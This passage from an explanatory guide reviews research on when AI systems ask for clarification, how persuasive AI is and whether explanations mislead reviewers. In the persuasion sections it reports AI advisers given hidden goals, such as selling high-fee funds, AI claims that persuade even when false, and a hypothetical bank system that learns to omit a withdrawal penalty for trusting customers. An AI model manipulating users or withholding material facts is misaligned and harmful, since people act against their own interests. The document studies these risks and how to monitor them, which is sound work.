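| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models called more than half of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but none asked for clarification more than 5% of the time, partly because the prompt told them to answer. The passages made eight models ask even less often, but they also raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer the question. An office assistant that searches company files before replying could have the same problem. If it finds a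 March invoice from Harlow for £1,200, it may settle on £2,400 without mentioning the other reading.

Models recognize ambiguity less reliably than the word "knowing" in the title suggests. Qwen2.5 14B labeled 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, with gaps of about 24 percentage points between the two rates. If a company had its system request clarification whenever the model labeled a request ambiguous, users would therefore get many unnecessary questions.

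These are old models. Newer ones ask more often when they have a tool for it, but how often varies by model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, by which time a payment agent might have sent the money.

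Adding "ask if anything is unclear" to the prompt may not help much. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

### Asking again after an unhelpful reply

One clarifying question may not be enough, because people give vague or contradictory replies. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by pairing 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of user: precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong and unwilling to clarify. At each turn of the resulting 6,120 conversations, which lasted two or three turns, ten models had to choose whether to ask a question or answer the request.

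All ten models chose correctly less often on the third turn than on the first. GPT-4.1 fell from 77.7% to 55.9%, and the small model Qwen2.5 7B from 87.4% to 20.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (89.4% to 79.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (75.1% to 66.5%) fell less. Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower on the second turn than on the third, but the second turn includes the precise and refusing users, for whom the right choice was to answer. The third turn is the fairer comparison with the first because it has only the four unhelpful kinds of user, who generally need another question. Most models tended to accept a poor reply and answer anyway.

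Some models also asked for clarification too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37% of users after they gave a precise reply, and Gemini answered only 14.5% of users after they refused to clarify. The benchmark counts answering after a refusal as correct, which is reasonable for a film recommendation, but a payment agent whose user won't say which amount they meant should hold the payment and pass it to someone else.

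The study used simulated users and very short conversations, so it provides little evidence about what happens after twenty turns. It does show that a system can ask a good first question and still act on the wrong meaning.

### Why more questions can make results worse

The quality of clarifying questions matters more than their number. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested this on software bug reports with details such as error messages removed. A model could ask one round of questions before a separate coding agent attempted the repair. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. The coding agent was always the same, so differences in its success came from the questions.

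| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, the trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions and recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It scored 1.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5, but that is a difference of three bugs out of 250, too few to call it better.

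CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were specific to the bug, that the user could answer, that didn't repeat what the bug report already contained, and that sought the information most closely linked to a successful repair. As a result, 26% of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

As models asked more questions, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions. Each extra question takes the user's time, and a useless exchange gives the agent irrelevant text to work with. Users can easily answer "Which Python version?", but if asked "What is the optimal version?" they are likely to guess, and the agent may treat the guess as a fact.

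When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful. That may be right, but GPT-5 nano still reached 29.6% with questions that were just as hard to answer, so answerability can't be the whole explanation.

### Detecting ambiguity by comparing answers

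A system that rarely asks on its own needs some other signal that a request is unclear. One method is to collect several answers to the same request and see whether they disagree. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, do this with five different models. For the cleaning bill, it would work like this:

1. Each of the five models proposes a payment. Three propose £1,200 and two propose £2,400.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning, so "£1,200" and "twelve hundred pounds" count as one answer.
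3. It measures the spread by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Here that is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all five agreed, it would be zero.
4. A model writes a clarifying question and a simulated reply, and the five models answer again with that reply included.
5. The software compares the entropy before and after. If the reply is "£1,200 is the total", all five should propose £1,200, and the entropy falls to zero. A question about Harlow's bank details would leave the models split three to two, so it isn't worth asking.

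Yang and colleagues treat a request as uncertain if its entropy is at least 0.45. With five answers, the entropy is 0.50 when just one differs from the rest, so any disagreement makes the request uncertain.

Clarifying a request also helps to separate ambiguity from a lack of knowledge. If the models' answers still differ once the meaning is fixed, the models probably lack the knowledge to answer, and asking the requester another question won't help.

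The method fails most dangerously when the models agree on the wrong interpretation. All five might treat £1,200 as the total, which gives an entropy of zero even if the manager meant £2,400. Yang and colleagues therefore add one model to judge whether the request lacks something essential, and another to settle disagreements between that judgement and the entropy signal. This procedure produces training examples for a single model, which then decides by itself when to ask for clarification. On one public benchmark, a model trained on the entropy signal alone decided correctly 48.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Combining the signals raised this to 62.0%, and further training raised it to 65.2%.

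Nahum and colleagues argue that comparing a model's answers is the wrong way to detect ambiguity, since two meanings can lead to the same answer and one meaning can lead to several. Their method has a model list the input's possible meanings, merges those that say the same thing, and measures the spread of what remains. It needs 4 to 26 times less generated text than comparing answers, but is only slightly more accurate. Given one ambiguous and one clear input, it ranks the ambiguous one as less clear 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that compares answers and 50% for guessing.

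A third approach checks whether a model gives the same answer again after rewriting the question to fit it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, by Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), a model lists possible answers, writes a version of the question for which each would be the only correct answer, and then answers each version several times. It keeps the answers that it reliably gives again. The model should abstain if it keeps none, answer if it keeps one, and ask for clarification if it keeps several.

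That rule can lead the model to answer a question the user didn't ask. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model with information about only one film will be left with one answer and give it, even if the user meant the other film. The check also misses meanings the model never listed and errors it makes consistently.

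None of these methods is accurate enough to be the only basis for releasing a payment. Disagreement justifies asking a question, since asking takes little effort, but agreement is weak evidence that the request was clear. For serious actions, a fixed rule that the agent asks whenever the instruction omits the exact total or the recipient is safer.

### Choosing between asking, answering and escalating

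Before doing any of these, the system should check the records it already has. If the contract sets Harlow's fee at £600 a month, the manager almost certainly meant £1,200 in all. If the records don't settle the matter, there are four options:

| Option | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Ask the requester | The meanings lead to different actions, and the requester can easily answer |
| Answer and state the assumption | One meaning is much more likely, and a mistake is cheap to undo |
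| Answer for each meaning | There are only a few, and the output is information rather than an action |
| Pass it to a person | The requester can't or won't settle it, or the problem is one of knowledge or authority |

Suppose Harlow has no written contract, and the amount in similar past instructions was the total 80% of the time. Asking costs £3 in staff time and delay. If the agent pays £1,200 when £2,400 is due, sorting it out costs £40. If it pays £2,400 when £1,200 is due, the mistake costs £150 on average, because Harlow may return the money late or not at all.

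If the agent doesn't ask, the expected cost is 0.2 × £40 = £8 for paying £1,200 and 0.8 × £150 = £120 for paying £2,400. Asking costs £3, so the agent should ask. The best question is "Should Harlow receive £1,200 or £2,400 in total?", because the manager can answer it with one number. If the agent asks "Could you clarify the payment?", the manager might just repeat the original sentence.

If the chance that the manager meant £2,400 were below 7.5% (£3 ÷ £40), it would be cheaper to pay £1,200 and state the assumption: "Paid £1,200 as the total for both months. If you meant £1,200 a month, another £1,200 is due." The message has to go to the manager, because a wrong payment won't be corrected if the assumption is only recorded in a log that nobody reads.

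Answering for each meaning would suit a question such as "How much of the cleaning budget will be left?", because the agent can give both figures and the assumption behind each. It can't make both payments, but it can draft both and let the manager release one.

If the manager replies "yes, for both months", the agent should ask once more and then pass the case to whoever agreed the price with Harlow, or to a deputy with authority over the budget. It should include both possible amounts and the manager's replies. An approver in the finance department who knows nothing about the arrangement would have to guess.

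If the bill is due today and the agent can't reach anyone, it can pay £1,200, because Harlow is owed at least that much on either reading. It can hold the other £1,200 until someone answers.

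## Reviewing outputs written to persuade a particular person

Harlow Cleaning will complain if the payment agent guesses wrong, but people persuaded by a message to make a poor decision may never do so, since the decision feels like their own.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to write to 20,000 savers and persuade them to move their money into a five-year account. One customer's letter correctly says that her £30,000 now earns 1.5%, that the five-year account pays 4.5%, and that she would earn £900 more in the first year. But she plans to buy a house in six months, and closing the account early costs a year's interest, or £1,350. The new account would have paid her only £675 by then, so she would lose £675, whereas her old account would have paid her £225, so switching would leave her £900 worse off.

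A reviewer could trace every figure in the letter to a reliable source and approve it, even though it doesn't mention the penalty for early withdrawal. That omission matters only to a customer who will need the money soon. Someone who won't touch their savings for five years might welcome the same letter.

The reviewer also can't learn anything about the other 19,999 letters from reading one. The system might mention the penalty to customers who have complained before and omit it for those who never have. This pattern can develop without instruction if the bank tunes the system to get more customers to accept, and trusting customers accept more often when the letter omits the penalty. In each letter, mentioning or omitting the penalty would still look like an ordinary choice of emphasis.

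### How AI compares with human persuaders

Research on older models found that AI persuaded about as well as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Results varied a lot between studies. The model, topic and format seemed to explain much of that variation, though seven studies are too few to be sure. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

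Newer models are much more persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

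| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose their own topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, did not clearly improve their performance.

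The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

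The recipient is therefore a poor reviewer of the facts, and a professional reviewer would struggle to keep up. If a 14-minute conversation contains 37 claims, checking them at two minutes each takes 74 minutes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3p, and a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6p. The conversations took place by text between strangers, and the participants were volunteers from online panels. The canvassers might do better in person.

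When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A bank could therefore give customers time to change their minds, but the usual two weeks may be too short. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

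### What the 81.2% figure measures

Whether AI persuades is a separate question from whether it persuades better when it knows something about the recipient. For the second question, people usually quote a figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 900 people had short debates with another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side.

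The comparison is with human opponents who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of personalisation. GPT-4 without personal information had 21.9% higher odds than people did, although that difference could be due to chance.

Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The original article called this difference statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* changed the p-value to 0.07 and withdrew the claim that the study had shown an advantage over GPT-4 without personal data. The advantage may still be real, and even large, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

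Odds are also easy to mistake for probability, but raising the odds by 81.2% raises the probability by less than that. If someone has a 50% chance of being persuaded, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64.4%. If the chance starts at 20%, it rises to about 31%.

Both mistakes appear in later work. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues at one point describe the result as an "81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization". They also used it to decide how many participants to recruit. In their own experiment, personalised texts from GPT-4 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Some papers cite an earlier version with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which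 gives 81.7% for the same comparison.

### How much personalisation adds

Larger studies suggest that personalisation adds little on average. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers tested three ways of personalising: putting the person's opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on personal data, and using that data to pick the most persuasive of several replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points but made its claims less accurate.

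Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested single 200-word messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics moved opinions by 4.83 points and generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved them by only 3.12. Using nine characteristics worked no better than using one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they stress that this doesn't prove personalisation can't work, since they tried one model and one kind of prompt.

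Other results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, across studies with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones.

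The evidence on donations is mixed too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, each with about 650 people, in which participants saw six charity appeals and could give away up to ten cents. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone else's. Correct tailoring increased donations only in the second experiment, and wrong tailoring reduced them only in the first. In both experiments, AI-written appeals raised slightly more than human-written ones.

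These averages don't show that personalised messages are safe. Most of the studies tailored messages to broad traits such as age, politics or personality. Hardly any tested the kind of detailed knowledge the bank has, such as that a customer has just paid for a house survey or is overdrawn by the 20th of every month. Personalisation also lets a sender tell different people different things, which can be harmful even if the tailored letters are no more persuasive than a generic one. But a generic letter from a good model is also persuasive, so a policy of reviewing only personalised messages would miss much of the risk.

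### What the EU AI Act bans and what it requires publishers to disclose

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Both have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaches them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

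The bank's letter probably falls short of this. According to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising isn't in itself manipulation, and a regulator might not consider £900 a significant harm. The bank's legal risk would be much greater if the system regularly left out the penalty for customers in financial difficulty. The first ban also covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that wasn't the aim, so good intentions alone wouldn't be a defence for a bank that had never compared its letters.

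Article 50 sets a separate rule for published text. According to *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026), since 2 August 2026 organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has had substantive human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act itself requires only "a process of human review or editorial control", without the word "substantive". Publishers relying on this exemption would still be wise to record who reviewed the text, which sources they opened and what they changed.

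This rule doesn't cover the letter to the saver, which is private, but it would cover an AI-written article on pension reform that the bank published on its website. A label may do little to protect readers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. In the GPT-4 debates, participants who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed they were facing a person, though it isn't clear which caused which. If a published text could mislead people about something important, the publisher should review it even if it carries a label.

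### A procedure for reviewing persuasive messages

The bank can't have someone read every letter. At four minutes each, 20,000 letters would take about 1,330 hours. Reviewers can instead examine the campaign as a whole and then use samples and software to check individual letters:

1. **Identify the sender's goal.** Write down what the message is meant to make the recipient do, what the sender gains from it, and who would be worse off for agreeing.
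2. **List the personal data used,** including anything the system infers, and ask whether recipients would expect it.
3. **Compare the versions** sent to different people.
4. **Check the facts, then the omissions.** Ask which fact would be most likely to change the recipient's mind, and whether the message includes it.
5. **Decide which goals and audiences need approval beforehand.**

The savings campaign is meant to get customers to lock up their money for five years, which gives the bank cheap, stable funding. The obvious losers are customers who will need the money sooner, so the simplest remedy is to exclude anyone whose account suggests a house purchase or regular overdrafts.

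A system may use the same personal data to protect customers and to choose its arguments. If it does, the reviewer needs to know, and the list of data they receive should include data that people don't realise they are providing. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with 24 people who wore headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings and instructions to adapt to them. Participants learned of this only halfway through the study. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings, compared with 12 of 46 without them, though the size of the effect is very uncertain with so few participants. Nobody could have told from the transcripts what readings the chatbot had received.

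To compare versions, the bank can start with the most important fact, the early-closure penalty. Software can search all 20,000 letters for it and count how often it appears for each group of customers. If people have to read the letters instead, 50 from each group are enough to reveal a large gap, such as 90% against 40%, but reliably detecting a gap of 90% against 80% takes about 200 from each. Reviewers can also give the system the same invented customer twice, changing only the age from 35 to 75, and see what else changes in the letter.

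The omission test takes judgement, because every message leaves something out. The reviewer can ask whether a customer who later learned the missing fact would feel cheated. For the five-year account, a customer would clearly feel cheated on learning about the penalty, but not on learning the fund manager's name. Once reviewers have settled which facts are essential, the bank can require them in the main text of every letter, not just behind a link, and have software block any letter without them.

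Approval beforehand should depend on what the message asks for and who receives it:

| Message | Suitable review |
|---|---|
| A reminder about a dental check-up | Check a small sample afterwards |
| An offer that the recipient can easily cancel | Approve the goal and the essential facts, and compare versions |
| An appeal about savings, debt, medical treatment or voting | Approve the goal, the audience and the data used before anything goes out |
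| Any appeal aimed at people because they are ill, bereaved, in debt or under age | Refuse by default, and let a senior person outside the sales team approve exceptions |

The reviewer shouldn't work for the team whose bonus depends on the response rate. They should also know that a system that writes persuasive letters can write a persuasive justification of them, a problem with AI explanations in general.

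### Why live conversation is harder to review

These measures only partly work when the customer is chatting with the system. The bank can approve a letter before sending it, but a chatbot writes each reply after reading the customer's last message. If every reply had to wait four minutes for a reviewer, most customers would leave. Yet conversation is more persuasive than a single message. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

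Repeated conversations may also build trust, whether or not the system is personalised. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because of the repeated contact rather than personalisation.

The bank can still approve the chatbot's goal, instructions and available data, and test it on invented customers before release. It can also limit both the length and the speed of replies. Together, these limits removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters and left fewer claims to check. Most usefully, the bank can put the review at the point where the customer commits. The chatbot may explain the five-year account, but before any money moves, the bank states the penalty and asks when the customer will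 need the savings, using a screen the chatbot can't alter. The bank refers anyone who answers "within five years" to a member of staff.

Reading transcripts afterwards helps to find patterns and compensate people, but it comes too late to stop a bad decision. Stopping one requires monitoring the conversation as it happens.

### A second model that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI model could review outputs written to persuade a particular person. Their "warden" reads the conversation and can privately warn the user. It can't see the other model's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user can ignore the warnings.

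In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker fee. Some people had the warden for all four decisions and the rest for none.

People made the choice that the adversarial adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Some of them would presumably have made that choice without any manipulation, so 65.4% overstates how often the adviser steered people, but the 35-point drop is a fair measure of the warden's effect. The warden helped most with investments (a 45-point drop) and least with hiring (a 19-point drop, which could be chance). Giving the adviser the user's personality scores and experience made no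 significant difference, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest talk about the best expected return as suspicious and encouraged some users' fear of the worst case. The harm was less clear in the file task, where users often responded to a warning by sharing only the files needed instead of a whole folder, arguably a better decision.

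Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a manipulated decision does as much harm as a good decision spoiled by the warden, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are adversarial (8.6 ÷ 43.6). Few organisations should expect a rate that high from their own chatbot. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm, the break-even rate falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense when someone is deciding whether to transfer their life savings than when they are choosing a phone tariff.

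The warden doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors. In the experiment, it was an older, weaker Gemini model than the adviser. Across 16,212 conversations in which another AI played the user, wardens cut the adversaries' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even much weaker wardens reduced it by an average of 21 percentage points. Simulated users aren't good evidence about real ones, but these results agree with those from the experiment.

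The warden needs the product's full terms as well as the conversation. If the bank's chatbot never mentions the early-closure penalty, a warden that checks only the conversation may miss the omission. A bank that earns money when customers accept an offer also has little reason to pay for warnings that lead some of them to refuse, so the team that sets the chatbot's sales targets shouldn't control the warden.

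## Protecting reviewers from convincing but wrong explanations

AI-written arguments can also mislead a bank's own staff. When a lending system refuses an application, it can add a paragraph of explanation, which an analyst reads before deciding whether the refusal is right. If the system has wrongly counted a severance payment as no income, the explanation may be that someone without an income can't repay a loan. That reasoning is sensible but rests on a mistake, and it could persuade the analyst to uphold a wrong refusal.

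An explanation helps a reviewer find errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A language model can usually argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, so its explanation may simply make the reviewer more willing to accept either.

### How agreement can rise while the catch rate falls

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 AI decisions without explanations, then 100 similar decisions with explanations. In each batch, 90 decisions are right and 10 are wrong.

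| | Accepted without explanations | Accepted with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right decisions | 81 | 88 |
| 10 wrong decisions | 5 | 7 |

The analyst agrees with 95 decisions instead of 86. The wrongful override rate falls from 10% to about 2%, but the catch rate also falls, from 50% to 30%. Because most of the AI's decisions are right, total mistakes drop from 14 to nine. A manager who looks only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations had improved the review. But if a missed error costs £2,000 and a wrongful rejection £200, losses rise from £11,800 to £14,400.

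The analyst probably also feels more confident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Predicting a model's answers differs from finding its errors, but an experiment cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests why confidence might rise in both cases. People in that experiment took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging what it said.

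### Explanations of answers that people can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

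One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
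| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The after-the-fact explanation raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. But the trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and people who saw it made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments for and against. Summaries, like arguments for and against, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less.

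The differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in the share of wrong answers accepted (from 54.2% to 46.9%) could easily be due to chance.

If the results are taken at face value, the choice between a trace and arguments for and against an answer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The arguments led people to reject about seven more of every 100 wrong answers than traces did, but also about seven more of every 100 right ones. For a lender whose system is wrong 5% of the time, the arguments are worth using only if missing an error costs at least about 20 times as much as rejecting a right answer.

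Arguments against an answer can also lack substance. In one example, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without finding any in the solution. Reviewers should give weight to an objection only if it identifies an error they can locate.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. They called the after-the-fact explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the trace in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Participants seem to have called explanations helpful mainly because they found them convincing, so an organisation shouldn't choose explanations by asking reviewers which ones they like.

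### Whether persuasive wording makes it worse

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues varied how persuasive explanations were written to be in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

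Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would make decisions less accurate. They found no such effect, and no kind of explanation made decisions more accurate. But people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive version had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance. People relied on the AI somewhat less with the extreme version than with the other two, perhaps because they found it overdone.

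A later, unplanned analysis suggests why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy even though the AI was usually right. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. About 31% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read a persuasive one, but that difference could be due to chance.

People also took longest to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared on the screen, word by word, so a reviewer's total time at work would be higher because it includes reading the text as it appeared. In terms of the cost rule, these explanations raised k without improving the decisions.

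### A test in which explanations helped

Explanations did much better in an experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. They measured how often students agreed with a right answer and how often they rejected a wrong one and chose the correct option.

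| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

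A lender couldn't expect the same gain from a more accurate system. At these rates, and if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, review improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Without the explanation, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 58% of the time. The explanation made the students far better at reviewing a system that errs 40% of the time, but they would still worsen the results of one that errs 5% of the time.

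Cohen and colleagues found no sign of the benefit seen on the LSAT when they tested 100 other students on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. Students who read a model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI support. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so they don't prove that explanations did harm.

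### What could explain the difference

The most likely reason is that LSAT readers could check each claim in the explanation against the passage, since the question contained everything they needed in ordinary language. With the visual puzzles, they had to translate words back into shapes. The exam candidates usually lacked the knowledge to check a step in the physics, and Marusich's participants could not have worked out whether a particular student had passed, however careful they were.

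For the LSAT explanations, the model was also prompted to say briefly how each of the four options related to the question, so readers could compare the options instead of reading a case for only the AI's chosen answer. This resembles Palod's arguments for and against. It may not be the whole reason the explanations helped, because the experts' set also included explanations of wrong options and helped less.

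Cohen and colleagues point out that their two tasks differed in several ways, including the model used, so the results can't isolate a cause. Each LSAT group had only 20 people, all students with a background in science or technology.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also suggests that checking explanations against the evidence helps. Participants had the evidence available when they assessed claims, and some reported finding AI errors this way. Explaining the AI's uncertainty worked no better than explaining its verdict.

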